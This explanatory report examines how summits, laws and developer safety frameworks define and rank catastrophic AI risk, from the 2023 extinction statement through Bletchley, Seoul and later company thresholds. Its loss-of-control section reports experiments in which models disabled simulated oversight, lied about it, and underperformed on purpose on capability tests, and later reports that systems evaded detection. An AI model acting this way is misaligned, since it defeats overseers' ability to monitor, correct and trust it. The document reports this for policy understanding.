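# How Frontier AI Developers and International Summits Describe Extreme Risks from the Most Capable AI Systems

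## What counts as a frontier model and an extreme risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, the heads of several companies that train them have warned that such systems could help somebody kill a very large number of people, or could escape human control. Governments have addressed parts of this warning in summit declarations and laws, and companies have addressed parts of it in voluntary commitments. The same few terms recur in these texts, but their meanings sometimes differ.

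### Models, developers and weights

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than having it written out line by line. Its developers pass enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting strengths are called the model's weights. Because the developers never specified the model's behaviour, they cannot fully predict it, and much of the worry about controlling AI comes from this unpredictability.

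*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, unlike a chess program, which performs only one. The report is a review of the evidence that governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), those governments defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included some specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

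Under a comparison of this kind, the models that count as frontier change over time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 has long since fallen behind it, though it is no less capable than it was then. Legislators tend to want a firmer definition. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, uses a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The same legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk too.

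A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models. Under California's definition, a company qualifies as soon as it starts the training run, before it has a model to sell. A company that only builds an app on another company's model is not a frontier developer.

Many frontier developers do not release their models' weights. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls or rents, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. This benefits researchers, as well as firms that could never afford to train such a model. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer cannot recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what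 they do. "Open source" is a stricter term that also covers things like the code and training data, and people still disagree about how much of these a developer must release to qualify.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. "Extreme risk" here covers two things that the warnings often conflate.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or vast economic damage, though the threshold varies by source. California sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its own future. Fifty casualties and the death of everyone alive differ by about eight orders of magnitude, and a speaker who calls AI "potentially catastrophic" could mean anything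 in that range.

An existential catastrophe does not have to kill anyone. People might survive, even comfortably, but lose the ability to decide what happens to them. Insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who give the same figure may therefore be predicting different events.

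"Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread adoption, such as lost jobs. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which is much closer to catastrophic risk.

### The routes to extreme harm

Most of the warnings describe either misuse, in which people use an AI system for attacks, or loss of control, in which the system acts outside human direction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named both dangers to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, added a third, the concentration of power.

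Biological weapons are the usual example of misuse. Starting an epidemic takes a pathogen, equipment, materials and considerable skill. A model can supply some of the skill by pulling together scattered literature, explaining it to a beginner, and helping when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. People otherwise need years of laboratory work to learn that kind of troubleshooting. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Sceptics base much of their case on the fact that a model cannot supply the equipment or the regulated materials.

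The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Researchers run "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with, say, only the internet. A realistic test of weapon-making could break national laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Early studies found little or no effect. A later study, of models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. In 2025, each released a model with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level.

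The risk from chemical weapons arises in much the same way, but the worst case is smaller because a poison does not spread from person to person as a virus can. Specialised software also contributes to both risks. Scientists train some AI models only on biological data, and one group used such a model to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. General-purpose models can increasingly operate these tools for users, which makes it harder to separate the dangers of frontier models from those of narrow ones.

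A cyberattack also proceeds in stages. The attackers pick a target, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits the weakness, maintain their access, and then steal or destroy what they came for. Attacks need skilled people, which has always limited how many anyone can run at once, and AI loosens that limit. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of a break-in.

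Most cyberattacks end in theft or extortion and kill nobody. The extreme case is an attack on systems that people depend on to stay alive, such as energy, water or hospitals. Cyber defence has one advantage over biological defence, because a tool that finds weaknesses for an attacker can also help the software's owner find and repair them. Bengio and colleagues do not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Under California's law as worded, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a hacker closely supervised would seem to fall outside the definition.

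Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. On their account, three conditions must all hold. The system must have the necessary abilities, such as carrying out long plans, hiding what it is doing, and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. It must also tend to use those abilities against the wishes of the people in charge. And somebody must have put it where it can do damage, for example with access to a power grid or a cloud computing service and permission to act there.

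A system can have such a tendency even when its developers want the opposite, because alignment can fail without anyone intending harm. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and hold acceptable values. Sometimes developers reward a stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, training models on feedback from human evaluators made them better at convincing the evaluators but no more accurate. In other cases, the model learns the wrong lesson from sound examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

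Some laboratory results come closer to catastrophe than a missed coin does. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they did. Some models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. These set-ups are artificial, and an instruction like "at all costs" encourages this kind of behaviour. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause a loss of control. They also found that experts disagree widely. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Bengio sounded more alarmed by September 2026, when Xinhua reported him telling the Security Council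 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

Recursive self-improvement could speed up all of these dangers. A model that can write code and run experiments can help build its successor. If the successor is better at that work, the next round goes faster, and the cycle repeats. Knowledge useful for weapons, skill at hacking and the ability to evade oversight might then all improve sooner, while the people who test models, repair software and write laws would still be working at the old pace. If the model that does the research is itself misaligned, people may also lose the chance to notice before it has shaped later models. Reuters, in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), described warnings around the Council meeting that AI systems could soon improve themselves. How far the cycle would run is uncertain.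 A shortage of data or energy could slow it, and Bengio and colleagues treat both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030.

### The meetings

Governments and companies have discussed these dangers at a series of international meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Host | Type of text or session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Declaration by governments |
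| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Company commitments; declaration by governments |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Joint statement |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Declaration |
| G7 summit, Évian | June 2026 | France | Leaders' talks with AI executives |
| UN Security Council, New York | 23 September 2026 | France, as Council president | Spoken statements |
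| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | Declaration by governments and companies |

France was involved in four of the seven. It co-chaired the 2025 summit with India's prime minister, as ThePrint reported, and brought the heads of AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). During its month as Council president, it convened the September meeting, which Shang and Tan covered in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The French presidency (Élysée) published the last text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose government signed it, published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

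Most of these texts are not legally binding. A government or company that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it cannot be taken to court for doing so. Speeches to the UN Security Council are not binding either, although the Council can pass resolutions that bind UN members. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Voluntary promises do sometimes become law, though. When California required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or face civil penalties, its legislators noted that the major companies had already been doing so voluntarily.

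### Five questions to ask of a warning

People who agree on every fact about a model can still describe its danger differently by choosing what to stress and what to leave out. These choices show in what they say about how severe the harm is, how likely it is, how soon it could come, where it comes from, and who should act.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments described a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether "deliberate or unintentional", arising from "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models.

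The governments described the possible harm as up to "catastrophic", but gave no number and did not mention extinction. They described its likelihood only as "potential", which could mean a chance of one in two or one in a million. They gave no date, though in the next sentence of the UK government's text they described a better understanding of the risks as urgent. They were clearest about the source of the harm. "Deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and loss of control, and in either case the harm comes from what the models can do. They did not mention the companies' commercial incentives or the governments' own use of AI. They also did not specify in this sentence who should act, but further down they assigned the developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

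## The 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three frontier developers signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's main prize, for their work on neural networks. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

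Read literally, the sentence compares priorities. The signatories wanted governments to treat extinction from AI as the kind of problem that pandemics and nuclear war already are, but they did not say that it was as likely as either, or how or when it might happen. The organisers went further in their press release, whose headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the size of the dangers. They clarified below it that they meant "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the release that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and asked for the same level of effort on AI.

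### Why the statement was so short

Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few worked at the leading labs. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

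Hendrycks left out the pause and every other policy. He told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" and that with a longer text "people might object to small details". People who disagreed about how AI might cause a catastrophe, or about what to do, could still sign one sentence. He also wanted to make the subject respectable. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private.

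Meyer thought the vagueness suited the companies, because it advertised the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. That is a fair description of the statement, but less fair to Altman, who had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation that same month. He had also backed government licences for the makers of large models and proposed an international agency for AI like the one that oversees nuclear energy. The statement he signed included none of these proposals, so someone who opposed them all could have signed it without contradicting themselves.

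Other critics objected to the focus on extinction. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. PBS reported a similar complaint, that AI makers' dire warnings hyped their products and distracted from regulating present problems. Hendrycks answered that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" and start on the potential catastrophes at the same time. He was surely right that it could, and a later section examines the evidence on whether it did.

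### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

The British government was already working on the subject when the statement appeared. Its science office, GO-Science (2023), had begun consulting experts on frontier AI in April and eventually spoke to more than 50. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Their joint text, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), also preceded the statement and records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three CEOs agreed to work with a new government taskforce on AI models, which had £100 million of initial funding.

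Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". This repeated the statement's comparison but omitted the word "extinction". The release also included endorsements from two signatories, both much milder than the statement they had just signed. Hassabis spoke of "incredible opportunities but also challenges", and Amodei called it "deeply important" to make AI safe.

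Five days later, in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. He also wanted the country to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. These ambitions make it hard to isolate the effect of the extinction statement, since Sunak had a taskforce to promote and an industry to attract. He used the statement as a public reason to act, but the money and his contacts with the companies were in place before it.

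Sunak used the extinction statement most openly in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with the risks from weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and read out the extinction statement in full. Almost at once he told people not to lose sleep over this risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious, however unlikely, and because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

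The second part is weaker than it sounds. Developers know their systems better than anyone outside, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have commercial reasons to describe those systems in particular ways. Sunak himself distrusted their judgement elsewhere in the speech. He said that the companies were the only people testing their own models, that they had incentives to compete on speed, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He proposed an AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing and an international panel to report on the science, but no binding rules, since Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

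### The government's risk paper

On the day of the speech, Sunak's government published its analysis of the risks, which included the discussion paper *Frontier AI*. The paper did not set out government policy, as its opening note made clear. Bengio was one of the eight experts who commented on it.

The writers sorted the dangers under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. They discussed degraded public information, job disruption and bias as societal harms. On misuse, they were cautious about biological weapons because experts disagreed about the size of the risk and studies did not yet control for what an attacker could learn from a web search. They were more confident about computer crime. They expected AI to make attacks faster, larger and more effective, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

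"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI", the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, describes two ways of losing control. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, and then find it hard to take back control. This can happen without any AI system seeking influence. In the second, AI systems actively try to gain influence, either because someone instructed them to or because training gave them goals that nobody intended.

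In 2023, there was little evidence that a system could take control in this way. Models could keep up coherent lies in simple deception games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that produced text favoring one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. No system could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, although some could do some of the steps involved. The writers concluded that catastrophic loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

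The government paper cited Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement as evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, and noted that the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement. For the sceptics' view, it cited an article that Bender had co-written. The statement is good evidence of what prominent people believed, or were willing to say they believed, but it adds no evidence about how likely extinction is, because the signatories gave neither a probability nor an argument.

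The writers used the word "overarching" for a different risk, which was that people would lose trust in AI and that future generations would permanently miss its benefits.

### Who came

The organisers limited the summit to about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the event, attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

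The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official guest list, names 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral bodies, 40 industry and related organisations, and 46 from academia and civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that half of the industry group had their headquarters in the United States. The list includes the non-profits behind both of that year's open letters, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on the harm AI does today. China's government was also invited, as were Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sunak defended the invitation in his speech, saying that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

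### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration turns to frontier AI in its fourth paragraph, later than a reader of the extinction statement might expect. It begins with the benefits of AI and its use in housing, employment, education and justice, then lists concerns such as fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, all of which it calls "critically important".

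The Bletchley Declaration extended its test for the frontier, matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, to "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A program that designs proteins has little in common with a chatbot, so it is unclear what it would mean for the program to "match or exceed" a general model's capabilities. The declaration also gives no criteria for deciding which narrow systems are "relevant".

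The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the summit's scope and was also published as an introduction for participants, had explained the organisers' thinking. They wrote that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that a general model might use narrow ones as tools. In the risk paper, by contrast, officials had said they would not cover powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but then found they had to discuss biological design tools anyway. The governments at Bletchley did not rule out narrow systems, which looks sensible because much of the later argument about biological risk concerns these tools.

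The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. They did not name chemical weapons, which Sunak had mentioned a week earlier. They also wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment had until then been mostly a researchers' term, and it now appeared in a text endorsed by both the United States and China.

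The signatory governments made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies that might differ, and support an international research network. They also "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No government committed to licensing models, testing them before release or stopping them. The declaration also does not mention that companies racing each other may spend too little on safety, a concern that officials had raised in the risk paper and Sunak in his speech.

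### The draft of 16 October

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes parts of a draft of the Bletchley Declaration, dated 16 October, that Bloomberg had seen. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The quoted passages differ from the final text in several places.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
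|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Where the harm comes from | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
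| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What frontier developers build | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The change from "significant" to "serious" probably means little. The drafters used "significant" to describe the capabilities, so keeping it for the harm would have repeated the word in the same sentence. "Serious" is, if anything, the stronger word.

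The loss of "dangerous" is more interesting, because the word occurs four times in the passages Bloomberg quoted and nowhere in the final declaration. Removing it four times looks like a deliberate choice rather than a matter of style. It also softens the text, since a "significant" capability may only be impressive, whereas a developer ought to test for a dangerous one.

It is not known who wanted the change. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's release on the day, still referred to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities". This suggests that British officials accepted the word and another government objected to it. But the evidence is weak, because a press officer could have been working from an old draft. The two texts also don't show whether any company asked for the edit. Bloomberg published extracts from one draft,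 so there may have been several rounds of changes over the next two weeks, some reversing others.

The edit about control changed the content most. The draft said AI systems might "seek" influence, which is the second of the two routes in the risk paper and the one the paper calls controversial. The final wording covers a system that does something its developers did not intend, without specifying what. Governments could accept this whether they feared power-seeking machines or thought them science fiction. The edit does not show that governments had rejected the idea that AI might seek power. The European Commission, for example, wanted attention to advanced systems' potential to escape control, according to Milligan and Deutsch.

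"Catastrophic" survived all of this. It was the word Sunak had been pushing for, and he got it.

### Extinction drops out

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence, and it does not compare the risks of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet the summit's host had read the extinction statement aloud six days earlier, and the companies whose leaders had signed it attended the summit.

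Nothing in the published record shows that the other governments struck out the word "extinction". It is also absent from the passages quoted from the October draft, and Britain may never have proposed it. Sunak had presented the risk as extreme, unlikely and disputed, and a host who wants China, the United States, India and the European Union to agree on a first text has good reason to leave out the most disputed claim. "Catastrophic" also covers extinction, so governments could accept the word without believing that AI might cause extinction.

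The Bletchley Declaration is less severe than the May statement but more detailed. It addresses where the harm might come from, identifies the fields that most worried the governments, and gives developers a particular responsibility. Hendrycks had left all such detail out of the May statement in order to collect signatures. The diplomats also needed signatures, but their main difficulty was the word "extinction".

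### The objections and the organisers' reply

Criticism of the summit's scope started weeks before it opened, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued that if governments defined AI safety mainly by extreme risks, every existing system would fall outside international governance. It said attention and money would go to speculative problems despite overwhelming evidence that current systems could cause significant harm and in many cases did.

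On 30 October more than 100 organisations put a blunter version to Sunak in an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and two campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and complained that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). They also attacked "speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", as quoted by UNI Global Union, one of the signatories, and pointed out that the companies trying to shape the rules were building those systems. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress thought the summit should discuss issues such as AI's role in the workplace, where she said it was already helping to decide how people work,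 who gets hired and who gets fired (Open Rights Group, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*).

The organisers had explained in the scope paper why the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. They did not dispute that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation mattered, but said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with them and that the summit would complement that work. The paper also listed ways for people not attending the summit to take part: four official events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, a ministerial round table with civil society groups, and question-and-answer sessions on social media.

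This is a reasonable reply about the agenda, since a two-day meeting cannot cover everything and the Council of Europe and the OECD were already working on AI. But it assumes that ministers would give those bodies comparable attention, which the critics doubted. The declaration's early paragraphs on bias and privacy partly addressed their concerns. The open letter is very unlikely to have prompted those paragraphs, since it appeared five days after officials had hoped to finish the wording, though earlier criticism might have.

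The reply answered the complaint about representation less well. "Dominated by Big Tech" was an exaggeration if it referred to numbers, because academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry on the guest list. Bell's narrower point holds up better, because the list includes no trade unions.

Some researchers who took the extreme risks seriously shared part of the critics' concern. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the declaration on the day it appeared and was heartened that countries from Kenya to China had endorsed it. But in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he also warned that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on the concrete harms of systems already in use, many of which fall on vulnerable people. He found that the safety policies six leading companies had published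 the week before still lacked key detail, and he wanted academics, civil society and governments to provide outside oversight. He wrote that the test would be whether governments cooperated on concrete steps, beginning with international standards and monitoring at the next summit, in South Korea.

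## The Seoul commitments and the numbers put on catastrophe

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. At Bletchley six months earlier, governments had only encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities, but in Seoul the developers promised to stop in some circumstances.

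### What the companies promised

According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models. In the framework, it would name the thresholds at which a risk, unless mitigated, becomes "intolerable", and describe how it would stay below them. If its safeguards could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, due in France in early 2025, and to be open about how they carried out the commitments.

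How much the pledge restricts a company depends on its thresholds for intolerable harm, which each company sets itself. Suppose two developers each find that a model might help someone kill ten thousand people. The pledge would stop a developer that had set its threshold at a thousand deaths, but not one that had set it at a million.

Shared thresholds would close that gap, and 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to develop some. The thresholds would define when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate safeguards. The UK government gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example. Companies and legislators have since written definitions that differ widely. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained more signatories by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

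### How a safety framework works

Several signatories already had frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework the same year. The Seoul commitments largely described what these companies already did, though the companies had now promised it to governments as well as to themselves.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual method. The company first decides which dangers to track. Each must have a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure progress along that route. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems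 that improve AI.

OpenAI sets two levels of capability in each field, called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can make a pathogen from start to finish without human intervention. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that OpenAI can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

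Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. If the scores are high enough, specialists may investigate further. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

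In Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds for *risk*, but OpenAI's High and Critical levels are thresholds for *capability*. A capable model may pose little risk if few people can use it and the safeguards hold, and a less capable one may pose more if anyone can download it. OpenAI addresses the difference by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It states how many deaths it considers severe, but not how much the safeguards must reduce the risk or what probability of causing those deaths it would accept.

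### Where each text draws the line

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that AI-driven manipulation did not meet this definition, and moved it to its ordinary usage rules.

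A year later, OpenAI adopted a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The dollar thresholds in the two OpenAI definitions differ by a factor of at least 200. The company acknowledges that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal definition.

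The figures of 50 and a billion come from California's SB 53, the transparency law described earlier. OpenAI's paraphrase is slightly narrower because the law also counts people who are seriously injured.

The EU's AI Act sets no such death threshold for "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm. OpenAI's legal framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Act's Code of Practice, covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, including election interference. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its other safety document a year earlier. The European rules probably explain its return, since a stolen election would not necessarily meet a threshold based on deaths or property damage. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release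 than on tests beforehand.

Anthropic puts no number on catastrophic risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the term has its "plain meaning" and refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with California's thresholds in separate compliance documents. It comes closest to a figure in a footnote about new biological and chemical weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions.

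### A cyberattack and a pathogen

Two hypothetical disasters show how much these definitions differ. In the first, attackers use a frontier model to shut down payment and delivery systems in several countries, causing $5 billion in losses but no deaths. In the second, someone makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help, and 2,000 people die.

The cyberattack costs five times California's limit, but under the law it counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's legal framework refers to *property* damage or losses. If the law does too, lawyers could dispute whether a week of lost sales qualifies.

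OpenAI's legal framework is easier to satisfy on oversight. The model need only have contributed materially, so an attack led by humans could count. The same attack is not severe under the company's Preparedness Framework, because its cost is 5 billion dollars and the threshold is "hundreds of billions", which means at least 200 billion. OpenAI might still have had to act beforehand, because a model that can carry out entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets is at the High level in cybersecurity. The company tracks that capability because of the risk of worse attacks than this one.

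Anthropic would not call the cyberattack catastrophic by its own definition, because $5 billion of losses would not destabilise the world. None of the four capability thresholds in its policy is specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern biological and chemical weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one concerns the automation of research.

The pathogen kills 2,000 people, which is 40 times the threshold in California's law. Those deaths barely meet OpenAI's higher threshold of "thousands", but OpenAI also counts grave injuries, and the outbreak would probably leave many more people seriously ill. The deaths alone would probably not meet Anthropic's standard.

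| Text | Line for people | Line for money | Cyberattack: no deaths, $5 billion | Pathogen: 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Large-scale harm | Large-scale harm | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
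| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No | Yes, narrowly |
| Anthropic | No number | No number | No | Probably not |

The table treats the disasters as finished events, whereas companies and legislators mostly write about risk, and Anthropic's definition is based on potential harm. An outbreak that doctors contained at 2,000 deaths might have killed two million. If a developer learned that its model had helped start such an outbreak, it could hardly call the matter minor just because doctors had contained it.

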